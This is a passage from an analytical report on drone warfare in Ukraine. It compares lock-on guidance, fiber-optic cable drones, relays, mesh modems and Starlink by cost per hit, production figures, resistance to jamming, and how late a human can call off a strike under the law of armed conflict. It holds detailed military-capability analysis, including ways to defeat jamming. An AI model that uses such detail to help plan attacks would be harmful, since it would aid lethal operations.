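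Pilots may also choose when to use the lock. The 75% figure would overstate its benefit if they mostly use it on large vehicles in the open, which are easier to hit anyway, and understate it if they save it for jammed targets they could hardly have hit by hand. A fair comparison would send drones with and without the module at the same kinds of target in the same week, and count every launch.

Whether the improvement is worth its price depends on the module. Azhnyuk's costs about $70. The essay on Tugendhat's site, citing *The New Yorker*, describes a Ukrainian factory that makes FPV drones for roughly $500 each. At a 15% hit rate, a $500 drone costs about $3,300 per hit. If adding a $70 module raised the hit rate to 30% per launch, the cost per hit would fall to $1,900.

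More expensive guidance has to raise the hit rate further to pay for itself. *Pentagon Supercharges Ukraine’s Drones With 33,000 AI Guidance Systems* (Khomenko, 2025) reports that in 2025 the US Department of Defense funded a $50 million contract for 33,000 Skynode S modules from Auterion, a drone software company. That is about $1,500 a module if the contract paid for nothing else. With the module on the same $500 drone and a hit rate of 30% per launch, each hit would cost $6,700, about twice as much as with the plain drone. The module would pay for itself only at a hit rate above 60%. This calculation leaves out the pilots' time and the danger they face on every extra launch, which Ukraine may value more than the hardware. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company that makes lock-on software, told Reuters that its product had made it possible to strike jammer-protected targets that hadn't been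 worth the cost before.

### 300 meters, 500 meters, one kilometer

The distance at which software can recognize a target affects how many drones lock on. CSIS says this distance has grown from 300 m to an average of 1 km in combat. But within a few months of that account, the manufacturer who called the technology "raw" in May 2025 put the limit for FPV cameras below 500 m. According to the Institute for the Study of War, he also said machine vision worked "mediocrely" on the tactical drones that fly along the front.

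CSIS and the manufacturer were probably describing different equipment. CSIS's average covers drones in general and draws on makers such as ZIR, whose kit includes its own digital camera. The manufacturer complained about FPV drones, many of which still had cheap analog cameras, and was happier with fixed-wing ones. Test conditions may also explain some of the gap. According to The Reset, Bohdan Sas, founder of the Ukrainian drone company Buntar Aerospace, told *MIT Technology Review* that Western companies boasted of target recognition they had tested on a single target in an open field. In reality, he said, everything is "really well hidden".

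Recognition distance matters because a drone must lock on before jamming cuts its link to the pilot. If a jammer protecting a truck reaches 300 m, software that recognizes trucks at 300 m has no time to lock on. If it recognizes them at 500 m, a drone flying at 25 m/s has eight seconds before it loses the link. At 1 km it has 28 seconds, enough for the pilot to check the picture and perhaps choose another target. With only eight seconds, many attempts will fail, which would lower the hit rate per launch, and pilots who do lock on will have had less time to check what they are aiming at.

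### How many guided drones there are

According to CSIS, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it made that year. In November 2024, Dmytro Vovchuk, chief operating officer of NORDA Dynamics, told Reuters that his company had sold more than 15,000 units of its targeting software to drone manufacturers and delivered over 10,000. The CSIS figure therefore can't be a full count of the guided drones in Ukraine, unless almost all of them used NORDA's software. Units and volunteers also buy drones outside the defence ministry's contracts, and manufacturers may not yet have installed some of the NORDA units.

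Vovchuk said that the company's systems had definitely destroyed three tanks and hit many logistics targets, as well as some field headquarters. Three tanks from 10,000 units is not a hit rate, because nobody outside the company knows how many units had flown by then, and tanks were only one kind of target. Vovchuk also explained that crews couldn't always confirm strikes, because the most valuable targets have the most jammers around them.

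Khomenko, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Auterion was due to deliver 33,000 modules to Ukraine by the end of 2025, ten times as many as it had shipped before. *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Auterion and the Ukrainian manufacturer Skyfall began delivering 50,000 Shrike FPV drones with the same module. The German government is paying for them, a defense source told Rozouvan. Janes reported that Ukraine has also asked for thousands of AI-guided drones from a joint venture between Auterion and the drone maker Airlogix, with production in Germany and first deliveries expected in 2026.

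| Period | Guided drones or modules | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine began buying | Nearly 2 million drones made | 0.5% |
| November 2024 | More than 15,000 NORDA units sold | Claimed capacity of 4 million drones a year | About 0.4% |
| 2025 | 33,000 Auterion modules due by December | 3 million FPV drones supplied | 1.1% |
| From July 2026 | 50,000 Shrike drones | Claimed capacity of over 8 million FPV drones a year | About 0.6% |

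Only the first row compares a national purchase with a national total, and even that row is probably incomplete. Each of the others compares one company's contract with the whole country's drones, so the true share must be higher. The Kyiv Independent describes AI, mostly lock-on, as "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones, which would mean far more than 1%, but it gives no count. Nobody has published a total for all the makers. Such a total would have to include The Fourth Law, which told CSIS that dozens of drone manufacturers were installing its module.

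Production capacity, meaning what factories could make with enough funding, is much higher than actual deliveries. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) puts capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year. Hubina (2025), in *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*, reports Defense Minister Denys Shmyhal's statement that the armed forces would have received 3 million by the end of the year, 2.4 million of them through the ministry's procurement agency. He said this was almost two and a half times the previous year's number, which puts 2024 at a little over 1.2 million. CSIS says that Ukrainian companies made more than 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024. Both figures can be right, since volunteers and units bought drones that never passed through the state's accounts.

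In March 2025, Ukraine's defense ministry planned to buy around 4.5 million FPV drones that year, according to Reuters' *Ukraine to sharply raise purchases of home produced FPV drones in 2025* (2025). Deliveries reached two-thirds of that number, but The Reset writes that Ukrainian production "had reached 4.5 million" by the end of 2025. Total production may have been that high, but the figure matches the plan so closely that someone may have reported planned purchases as actual production.

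Far fewer figures are available for Russia. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target its operator has chosen, in May 2025, but gives no quantity. Beskrestnov reported 30 to 50 V2U flights a day that month, equivalent to 900 to 1,500 a month. Ukraine received about 250,000 FPV drones a month that year.

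In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither army was using drones with AI or machine learning at scale. This is hard to reconcile with a jump in the hit rate from 15% to 75%. An army that needed only one-fifth as many launches per hit would want guidance modules on every drone it could equip, especially at $70 apiece. The institute blames more urgent needs and a shortage of money, computing power and specialists. It also cites a Ukrainian company commander who said the army was concentrating on fiber-optic drones at the time. That choice suggests that soldiers didn't yet see gains of that size from lock-on, or didn't see them reliably, though fiber may simply have been easier to obtain quickly.

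In September 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of the year, and that its forces were using more than 70 different systems based on AI or computer vision. It gave no starting number, so the increase doesn't show how many strikes there were. It also doesn't show that the hit rate improved, because launching ten times as many guided drones at the same hit rate would produce ten times as many hits.

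The shares of damage that officials credit to drones also leave out the drones that missed. Ukraine's security council said in January 2026 that FPV drones inflict 60% of Russian losses. In September Mykhailo Fedorov, by then the former defense minister, said that drones of all kinds carry out 95% of battlefield strikes, according to Thomas (2026), *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*. An army that has little artillery ammunition and launches 20 drones for every hit could report the same 95% as one that launches two.

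Olena Kryzhanivska, who writes a newsletter on Ukrainian weapons, gave a rough estimate in August 2026 that operator-controlled missions still make up the "overwhelming majority" of drone operations, with the human operator as the main decision-maker (Kryzhanivska, 2026, *Ukraine Drone Brief*). She was writing about the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, so she seems to be contrasting pilots with drones that choose their own targets. A flight on which the pilot locks on to a truck and then loses the link would probably count as operator-controlled, so the share of lock-on strikes could be large or very small under her estimate.

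## Keeping the pilot connected: fiber-optic cables, relays and satellites

While lock-on was still unreliable, both armies turned to a simpler answer to jamming, a fiber-optic cable between the pilot and the drone. Jamming can't break this link, so the pilot can still see the drone's video and steer it when it reaches the target. Relays, linked radios and satellites also keep the pilot connected, but they use radio signals, which the enemy can sometimes jam, and a satellite provider can switch off its service.

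### A drone on a glass thread

The cable is a strand of glass about as thick as a human hair. It sits on a spool in a tube under the drone and unwinds during the flight, as 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber-Optic Cable* (2026) explains. Commands and video travel through the glass as light. The drone doesn't need a radio receiver, so there is no radio link to jam.

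The Kyiv Independent compares these drones to the TOW, an American anti-tank missile from the Cold War that its crew steered through a wire. The cable also keeps the video clear when a pilot flies low behind a ridge or into a hangar. Devices that warn soldiers by picking up a drone's radio signals don't work either. The drone's electronics emit only extremely weak signals that are hard to detect, according to the U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones*.

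Russian crews also land these drones beside Ukrainian supply roads, wait, and take off again when a vehicle approaches, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026). A radio-controlled drone on the ground would usually lose its line of sight to the pilot. A cable lets the pilot watch the road until the battery runs low and choose which vehicle to attack.

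Manufacturers are fairly open about the drawbacks of fiber-optic drones. In *A Revolution in Drone Warfare*, Roche (2026) describes watching engineers from the Ukrainian company Technohawk test their first fiber-optic model in a forest near Kyiv in 2025. The thread ended up in one engineer's hair and in the bushes around him. The cable canister can weigh up to 5 kg, which leaves less capacity for explosives. It also makes the drone easy to see and, according to the same engineer, easy to bring down with a good shotgun. Viktor Zubenko, the company's chief executive, said fiber-optic drones are harder to maneuver than small FPV drones. The extra weight probably makes them slower too.

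The cable snags on branches and snaps if it bends too sharply. A passing car or animal can also break it, so Technohawk's chief engineer, Volodymyr Makhitko, considered these drones poorly suited to the woods of the Donbas, Kharkiv and Sumy regions. He added that cables can help the enemy find the crew. According to 404 Media, military bloggers in September 2025 described a 150-meter fence of rotating barbed wire designed to catch and cut the cables. They explained how it was meant to work but gave no results.

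The range of fiber-optic drones has grown quickly. Technohawk worked with 10 to 20 km of cable in 2025, and the longest known spools in 2026 hold about 50 km. Each extra kilometer adds weight and cost, so crews have good reason to carry no more cable than a flight needs.

### Russia scales up and Ukraine follows

404 Media dates Russia's first use of fiber-optic drones to 2023, and the Institute for the Study of War dates the first serious trouble they caused Ukrainian forces to mid-2024. Two Russian models, the Hortensia and the KVN, appeared at the Army-2024 exhibition, according to The Insider. The institute thinks Russian developers worked on fiber alongside machine vision so that they wouldn't have to wait for machine vision to mature. Fiber required no software breakthrough, and simple drones were easy to mass-produce.

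Fiber-optic drones first had a large effect in Russia's Kursk region, which Ukrainian troops had entered in August 2024. Ukraine lost 25% more vehicles there than Russia did, and the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, counts the drones among the causes. Many of the lost vehicles were supply trucks. *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* (Axe, 2026), a Euromaidan Press article, credits Rubikon, an elite Russian drone unit, with damaging or destroying hundreds of vehicles in a few weeks in spring 2025. Russia then moved drone units from Kursk to the front near Pokrovsk.

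Russia's large-scale adoption of fiber-optic drones took Ukraine by surprise, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). A Ukrainian captain at Pokrovsk told Roche in 2025 that the only ones he saw on his side were those that units had built themselves. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine surpasses Russia in FPV drones, but lags behind in fibre-optic craft* (2025), Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief, acknowledged that June that Russia had the advantage in number and range, with some of its drones flying up to 40 km. He had little reason to invent a Russian lead, and in January 2026 he still described Ukraine as "catching up".

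Ukraine's armed forces received 374,000 fiber-optic drones through the defense ministry's procurement agency in 2025, or about 31,000 a month, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). In less than four months of 2026, they received more than 92% as many, or at least 86,000 a month.

The best-known Russian figure comes from Alexey Chadayev, head of the drone developer Ushkuynik, who said in September 2025 that Russia was making more than 50,000 fiber-optic drones a month and had doubled production that year, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia doubles fiber-optic drone production in 2025, ISW says* (2025). He makes such drones himself, so he has an interest in reporting a large number. A month later, ISW relayed a Russian military blogger's complaint that there were too few fiber-optic drones to intercept Ukrainian heavy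 bombers. ISW thought Russian developers were probably putting cables on cheap Molniyas to make up for the shortage.

### How far each army depends on cable

Published estimates of the share of FPV drones that use fiber conflict. Axe writes that "most" Russian FPV drones now do, but his article later gives 60% for "certain key sectors" only, a figure from Tatarigami, the pseudonymous founder of the Ukrainian analysis group Frontelligence Insight. TechTrenches' *Silicon Valley Eats the War*, a newsletter, gives operators' estimates of about 60% for Russia and 15% for Ukraine. Operators know their own stretch of front, and Russia concentrates its fiber-optic drones where fighting is heaviest, so these estimates may not hold for the whole front.

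The Ukrainian share is better supported because it can be checked against deliveries. The procurement agency was due to supply 2.4 million FPV drones in 2025, so 374,000 fiber-optic drones would be just under 16% of them. The armed forces expected to receive 3 million FPV drones in total, which would put the share at 12%, or slightly higher if units also bought or built fiber-optic drones themselves.

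The only comparable check for Russia suggests a fiber-optic share below 60%. Axe says Russian forces launch 10,000 FPV drones a day, or 300,000 a month. If 60% of them used fiber, Russia would need 180,000 fiber-optic drones a month, more than three times the 50,000 Chadayev gave the year before, which would be a 17% share. Production has probably grown since, but it is unlikely to have tripled while cable became several times more expensive. The 60% estimate is reasonable for the sectors it describes but not for the whole front.

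The share of drones that use fiber is uncertain enough that either army could have more fiber-optic drones. In June 2026 Syrskyi claimed a 1.5-to-1 Ukrainian lead in total FPV drones, according to ArmyInform's *Ukraine holds 1.5-to-1 FPV drone advantage over Russia* (2026). If 15% of Ukraine's drones and 60% of Russia's used fiber, Russia would still have well over twice as many fiber-optic drones. If Russia's share were 17%, Ukraine would have more.

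Cable shipments don't settle the question. Axe, citing *The Washington Post*, reports that China exported 328,000 miles (528,000 km) of fiber to Russia in August 2025, or about 10 km for each of Chadayev's 50,000 drones, which is a plausible length. But the same article gives Chinese exports to Ukraine that month as 72 miles, enough for about a dozen drones. Most of Ukraine's cable must therefore have arrived by routes not counted in the export figures, and some of Russia's may have too.

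Some reports give a much larger figure, about 60 million km a year. Monitor's *Podatkovni centri sprožili krizo tudi na bojišču v Ukrajini* (2026), a Slovenian article on data centers and the war, gives it as Russia's purchases alone, while 404 Media gives 50 to 60 million km for Russia and Ukraine together. Chadayev's rate and the Ukrainian deliveries add up to roughly a million drones a year, so 60 million km would mean 60 km of cable on each, more than the longest known spool holds. Either the armies use far more fiber-optic drones than they have reported, or much of that cable goes to other uses.

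### The price shock

On May 10, 2026, the drone regiment analyst Dmytro Zhluktenko wrote in an X post, quoted by 404 Media, that a 50 km spool of fiber used to cost $300 and was now "easily $2500". *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026), published by the Kyiv Independent later that month, gives the same two prices without a source, so both reports may rest on one soldier's experience. Other prices also show a steep rise, but mostly to less than $2,500.

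| Source | Period | Price per km | Implied price of 50 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhluktenko, a buyer | Earlier, then May 2026 | $6, then $50 | $300, then $2,500 |
| Militarnyi | Before 2026, then early 2026 | $4–5, then $20–30 | $200–250, then $1,000–1,500 |
| Chinese supplier, to NORDSINT | March 2026 | $27.80 | $1,390 |
| *Financial Times*, via Vesti | Spring 2026, then November 2026 | About $4, then $30 | $200, then $1,500 |
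| The Insider, ordinary telecom fiber | Early 2025, then January 2026 | $2.34, then $5.84 | $117, then $292 |

The supplier's quote comes from NORDSINT's *Gone fishing* (2026), for which investigators posed as buyers for the Russian military industry. Vesti, a Russian state news site, got the November figure from the *Financial Times*. Drone fiber costs more than telecom fiber because it has to tolerate sharp bends. Winding the fiber onto spools and traders' markups may explain some of the remaining gap. Zhluktenko's $2,500 is therefore best read as the top of the range. According to Monitor, the Ukrainian drone company BlueBird Tech reported a tenfold increase between 2025 and 2026, which is steeper than the increase Zhluktenko gave.

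Builders of AI data centers were buying enormous amounts of fiber while drone makers' demand was also growing. Ukrainian drones had knocked out Russia's only optical fiber plant, in Saransk, in April and May 2025, leaving Russia dependent on China. According to Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones* (2026), Chinese suppliers began demanding full payment in advance, and manufacturers had to fill existing contracts at a loss. TechTrenches reports that the Ukrainian maker Ptashka stopped taking new orders after a supplier told it to pay another $20 per kilometer or take a refund.

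The *Kyiv Independent* argues that the price shock hurt Russia more, because Ukraine relies far less on cable. The *Financial Times*, according to Vesti, stresses that Ukraine is a weak buyer because hundreds of companies and middlemen purchase fiber separately. These accounts can both be true. Ukraine's defense ministry has begun adjusting contracts for price swings, and Ukrainian firms increasingly buy fiber in bulk and wind their own spools. The large drone deliveries in early 2026 don't prove that the army was willing to pay the new prices, because some of the drones probably came from contracts signed at the old prices.

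### Relays, carriers and linked radios

A relay is often a drone flying high above the front, with a clear line of sight to both the pilot and the attack drone, so the pilot still receives video when the attack drone drops behind a hill. The relay may also be much closer to the attack drone than the pilot is, which makes the signal stronger and harder to jam. But the enemy can still jam it, and if several crews depend on the same relay, they all lose their links when it is shot down. The Kyiv Independent reports that Ukrainian interceptors have brought down thousands of mid-sized Russian reconnaissance drones, and a relay of similar size faces the same danger.

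The simplest way to restore a jammed link is to switch to a frequency the enemy's jammers don't cover, which works until they cover that one too. The Russian FPV drone that Ukrainian forces captured in early 2024 carried an antenna for an unusual frequency, but electronic warfare had still brought it down.

Carrier drones bring smaller drones closer to the target before releasing them. Russian forces use the Molniya-2 this way, and in February 2026 Beskrestnov reported the first Gerbera carrying an FPV drone. A carrier saves the small drone's battery, but the pilot is now much farther away, so the carrier must also act as a relay or the small drone needs another connection. Russian sources cited by the Institute for the Study of War said that carriers attacking Zaporizhzhia used Ukrainian SIM cards. These would connect the pilot through Ukraine's own phone network, whose operators can cut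 the connection.

The alternative is to fly without a pilot. In May 2025 a Ukrainian startup said its carrier, the GOGOL-M, had flown its first autonomous missions and could deliver two FPV drones up to 300 km away. Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, said a new Ukrainian carrier with the same range could find and strike targets by itself. The institute considered the carrier's real effectiveness and autonomy unclear because the system was still being tested.

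In a mesh network, every drone relays the others' signals, so if one loses direct contact with the operator, its data can travel through its neighbors. Beskrestnov says Russia ordered special modems for this from Chinese manufacturers, at about $7,000 each, with links of 100 km or more, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian drones build self-healing relay chains using Chinese tech* (2025). One modem costs as much as 20 cheap FPV drones, but only a fifth as much as a basic Shahed-type drone, which costs at least $35,000, according to the Kyiv Independent.

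Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Beskrestnov was saying the Russians used these modems "everywhere". He recalled an intelligence tip about a contract for hundreds of thousands of them, which he had dismissed as unrealistic. At $7,000 each, even 100,000 modems would cost $700 million, so Russia either pays much less in bulk or has bought fewer.

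Axe writes that one has to jam all the drones in such a network, not just a few. That is true of bringing down the whole network, but a single drone is cut off if it can't receive signals from any of its neighbors, even if they can still receive signals from one another. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russia has to keep many drones with modems in the air at the same time, and its developers don't install the modems on every type.

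### Starlink and its off switch

Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, largely removes the problem of distance, because an operator can fly a drone from almost anywhere with an internet connection. The signal comes from overhead, so hills interfere with it much less. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute told the Kyiv Independent that the service is relatively cheap and almost impossible to jam.

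Russian forces also used Starlink, through terminals that Axe describes as smuggled and stolen. They began fitting the terminals to Molniya drones in November and December 2025, and to the BM-35, a larger one-way attack drone, in January 2026. The Molniya normally reaches about 30 km. With Starlink, according to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian crews hit vehicles on a highway up to 100 km behind the front. Beskrestnov put the BM-35's range with a terminal at up to 500 km.

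On February 1, 2026, SpaceX blocked Russian use of Starlink at the Ukrainian government's request, cutting a link that jammers had not been able to cut. Ukraine then allowed only registered terminals to operate in the country. A Ukrainian brigade in the Zaporizhzhia sector reported fewer Russian assaults and FPV flights, and Rubikon stopped giving detailed locations for its strikes. The Institute for the Study of War interprets this as a sign that the unit could no longer strike as far away. The institute expected Russia to need at least six months to recover some of the lost capability by other means.

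Molniya drones carried Starlink terminals until the end of January 2026, and Ukrainian accounts say that from May Russia was testing Molniyas without antennas over Zaporizhzhia. This sequence suggests one way that losing a link could lead to drones that don't need one. The Starlink shutdown may have sped up Russia's work on such drones but can't have started it, because Ukraine says the V2U had been flying with a computer and target-selection software since 2025.

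Ukraine depends on the same provider. The speed cutoff that Zelenskyy complained about in October 2026 shows that a service can stay on and still fail in the last seconds of a dive.

### What a fiber-optic drone has to achieve

A plain radio FPV drone priced at $350, the Kyiv Independent's low-end figure, would cost $420 with a vision module that has lock-on, which Azhnyuk prices at $70 for his own product. With a 50 km fiber-optic spool instead, the same drone would cost $650 at the old spool price of $300 and $2,850 at Zhluktenko's $2,500.

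A drone's cost per hit is its price divided by its hit rate, so the two drones break even when the ratio of their hit rates equals the ratio of their prices. The price ratio was 650 / 420, or 1.5, before the shock and 2,850 / 420, or 6.8, afterward. The last column below assumes that 30% of lock-on launches hit, the illustrative rate from the earlier calculation of drones per hit.

| Fiber-optic drone | Price | Times the price of the lock-on drone | Hit rate needed to break even |
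|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km at the old price | $650 | 1.5 | 46% |
| 50 km at $30 per km | $1,850 | 4.4 | Impossible (132%) |
| 50 km at $50 per km | $2,850 | 6.8 | Impossible (204%) |
| 20 km at the old price of $6 per km | $470 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 20 km at $30 per km | $950 | 2.3 | 68% |

A $2,850 fiber-optic drone would cost more per hit than the lock-on drone even if it never missed, unless lock-on succeeded on fewer than 15% of launches. The 20 km rows are probably closer to ordinary use, and at that range the price shock makes fiber expensive but doesn't rule it out.

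Reliable hit rates for fiber are as scarce as those for lock-on. Zubenko told Roche that Ukrainian drones hit their targets 80% of the time and Russian ones 25%. He sells Ukrainian drones, and it isn't clear that he meant only fiber-optic ones. A $650 drone costs about $810 per hit at 80% and $2,600 at 25%, compared with $1,400 for the lock-on drone. So even at the old price, the choice between fiber and lock-on depended on a hit rate that nobody had published with supporting counts.

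The price of the module matters as much. With an Auterion module at about $1,500, the lock-on drone costs $1,850, and the $2,850 fiber-optic drone is again only 1.5 times as expensive. Satellite control is another alternative. Oleksiy Babenko, who heads a Ukrainian drone company, told Militarnyi that a Starlink terminal costs about 18,000 hryvnias (roughly $420 at the exchange rate he used), compared with $700 for 35 km of bare fiber. A $350 drone with that terminal would cost $770 before the subscription, though a small FPV drone may not be able to carry one.

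The price comparison omits several factors. A $420 radio drone can't fly 50 km without a relay, so drones with the longest spools compete with larger drones as much as with FPV drones. A drone that can lift a heavy canister probably costs more than $350, and it carries less explosive. In fiber's favor, a cable that snags on a branch affects only one drone, whereas one jammer can stop many radio drones before lock-on. Fiber-optic drones can also reach targets in hangars, emit no radio signal for the enemy to detect, and show the crew what they hit, up to the moment of impact. When the target is a tank worth millions, the difference between $420 and $2,850 matters little if the cheaper drone can't get through.

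The calculation also leaves out the value of human control. Roy Gardiner, an analyst with the group Defense Tech for Ukraine, told 404 Media that the move toward partial autonomy would speed up as fiber-optic drones became less available. If he is right, higher optical fiber prices will lead armies to replace drones that a pilot can steer until impact with drones that a pilot may lose contact with several hundred meters earlier.

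### Until when a person can call off the strike

The methods differ most in how late a person can still change a decision and in what the drone does if the link fails before then.

| Method | Last chance to call off the strike | If the link fails earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Radio, flown by hand | Seconds before impact | The drone usually falls |
| Fiber-optic cable | Seconds before impact | The drone probably falls, unless it also has onboard guidance |
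| Relay or linked radios | Seconds before impact, if a relaying drone stays in contact | As for any radio drone of the same type |
| Starlink | Seconds before impact, or the start of a fast dive | Depends on the drone; a Hornet with an approved target continues |
| Radio with lock-on | The moment the link fails | The drone continues to the target |
| Carrier that finds and strikes targets by itself | Possibly takeoff | There may be no link to lose |
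| Molniya without an antenna | Takeoff | There is no link to lose |

If a drone flies at 25 m/s and its pilot needs two seconds to notice a person near the target and turn the drone away, a pilot connected by cable can start reacting as late as 50 m from the target. If the drone instead relies on lock-on after a jammer cuts the link at 250 m, the pilot must start by 300 m, 12 seconds before impact. A person can walk about 17 m in 12 seconds, compared with 3 m in two.

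The fiber pilot also sees much more at 50 m. With the simple camera assumed earlier, a standing person is 18 pixels high at that distance and 3 at 300 m. A fiber pilot may therefore recognize a mistake that a lock-on pilot never had the chance to see. Two seconds is probably optimistic for a heavy drone that turns slowly. A pilot concentrating on hitting a truck also may not look at anything else.

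A drone can also have both a fiber-optic cable and lock-on. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian developers added both fiber control and target acquisition systems to Molniyas in the summer and fall of 2025. If the cable on such a drone snapped after lock-on, the drone could presumably finish the attack alone, and its pilot, like one who had lost a radio link, would be unable to call it off. By contrast, a drone in cruise control has no target until its pilot reconnects, so there is no strike to call off.

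A pilot who stays connected may still choose to carry out an attack. On February 1, 2026, four Shahed drones struck a bus carrying miners near Ternivka, in the Dnipropetrovsk region, killing at least 12 people and injuring at least 16. Beskrestnov reported that Russian operators controlled the drones through mesh modems. If so, the operators could probably see the road and turn the drones away. They may have mistaken the bus for a military transport, or known it was a civilian bus.

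## What officials, laws and civilian harm records say about human control

If Russian operators did steer the drones that hit the bus near Ternivka, the attack was one of many in which an operator watching live video killed civilians. According to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, which verifies casualties individually, short-range drones killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 between February 2022 and April 2025. In 2025 as a whole they killed 577 and injured 3,288, more than double the casualties of 2024, and caused nearly a quarter of the civilian deaths the mission recorded that year.

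The mission puts FPV drones and drones that drop grenades in the same category and doesn't count drones with lock-on separately. It has no access to occupied territory, so it probably undercounts the victims of Ukrainian drones.

### Kherson

In May 2025 the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian drone attacks on civilians in the city of Kherson and nearby settlements on the right bank of the Dnipro amounted to the crime against humanity of murder. The attacks had killed almost 150 people since July 2024, and drones had struck pedestrians, cars, buses and ambulances. The area is within reach of Russian drone crews across the river.

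The commission interviewed residents and examined hundreds of videos, many from Russian Telegram channels. The drones sent live video, so their operators could see whom they were attacking, and the repeated attacks on people who were plainly civilians were hard to explain as a series of mistakes. In October 2025 the commission extended its findings to parts of the Dnipropetrovsk and Mykolaiv regions. It could not complete its inquiry into Russian allegations about Ukrainian drones in occupied areas, partly because it had no access.

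Requiring a human to choose every target would not have prevented any of the deliberate attacks, because a human chose those targets. But it does make responsibility easier to establish. Investigators used the video that let a pilot recognize a cyclist to show what he could see. When lock-on finishes a strike after the link fails, the end of that record is missing, and a pilot could more plausibly say that the drone had strayed.

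### What Ukraine and Russia say

Ukraine's stated position is that a human decides on each strike. CSIS found that commanders and manufacturers broadly agreed, but that Ukraine had no written strategy setting out its vision of autonomous warfare. Commanders wanted as much autonomy as would help them fight, with human input eventually limited to the decision to engage. CSIS thought that even this role could later shift toward general supervision. It also reported that operators can override autonomous functions, but in a lock-on strike they can do so only while the link lasts.

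Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon system when CSIS did its research, and without one the promise of human control is hard to check. A person could "decide on" a strike by marking one truck, by accepting a truck that the software has highlighted, or by sending a drone to attack any truck on a road. An official might describe all three as human control, though in the last case nobody has chosen the truck.

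*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov told The New York Times in late July 2026, shortly after he lost his post as defense minister, that Ukraine had tested an entirely autonomous system. His statement complicated the official position, and Kramer lists the system among those that select their own targets. Fedorov was in a good position to know, though he had promoted military technology for years and so had some reason to present Ukraine as advanced. His admission is more believable because it was awkward for a government that was drawing attention to Russia's autonomous drones.

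Testing such a system doesn't contradict the statement that Ukraine doesn't field one, but the line between testing and fielding is blurry in this war because both armies try out new weapons in combat. Fedorov's account doesn't confirm Kokhanovskyy's claim that autonomous drones killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar in 2024, because a fully autonomous system can be tested without killing anyone.

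President Zelenskyy has warned the UN General Assembly that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). His government is also preparing for this development.

Much less is public about Russia. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, its diplomats have argued that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide what form human control takes. The Russian military has published no known rule on who must approve a target when a V2U or a Molniya without an antenna attacks, or on what a drone should do if it recognizes no target.

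Russia's use of the drones gives some indication of its policy, though the evidence comes mostly from Ukrainian sources. Air defense officials in Zaporizhzhia told Kramer that Russia had aimed its autonomous drones at pumps and propane tanks at gas stations, and at military recruitment centers. The Ukrainian research group Molfar contrasts Russia's deliberate move toward full autonomy with a "civilized world" that keeps a human in the loop, but that contrast is too simple given Fedorov's account.

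### Lock-on under the law of armed conflict

Russia and Ukraine are both parties to Additional Protocol I of 1977, the main treaty on how armies may conduct attacks. Three of its principles matter most here:

- **Distinction:** attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives.
- **Proportionality:** they may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
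- **Precaution:** they must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or the harm would be excessive.

With lock-on, the pilot has to make nearly all of these judgments by the moment he marks the target. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the object in law, and confirming that this object is the one about to be struck. Sari argues that a person who selects the target beforehand can complete all four tasks before the weapon sets off.

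In a lock-on strike the pilot can in principle do the same. In practice he may have a few seconds and a target a few pixels wide, so the first two tasks are the hardest to do well unless a reconnaissance drone is also watching. The fourth task also depends on the tracker, because if the software switches to another truck, the drone strikes an object that nobody has verified.

The law judges the pilot and his commanders by what they could reasonably have known, so one wrong hit doesn't prove a violation. But they need to understand how the tracker behaves. The International Committee of the Red Cross makes this point about older precision weapons, saying that an attacker who uses satellite-guided munitions has to consider how spoofing would affect them. By the same reasoning, a unit that locks on to trucks in convoys should know how often its software switches from one truck to another, a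 figure that nobody has published.

Lock-on differs most from manual flight in whether the pilot can carry out the duty to cancel an attack. Once the link is gone, he can't see civilians who have stopped beside the target or turn the drone away from them. He doesn't necessarily break the rule, because it requires only what is feasible when a problem becomes apparent, and an artillery crew similarly can't recall a shell in flight.

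A drone pilot, by contrast, often knows in advance that he will lose control, so his legal responsibility shifts to the decision to lock onto a target and the choice of weapon. He has to allow for whatever could foreseeably change during the seconds without a link, which is far more in a village street than on an empty field road. He can shorten that time by waiting until the drone is closer before locking, but he risks losing it to jamming first.

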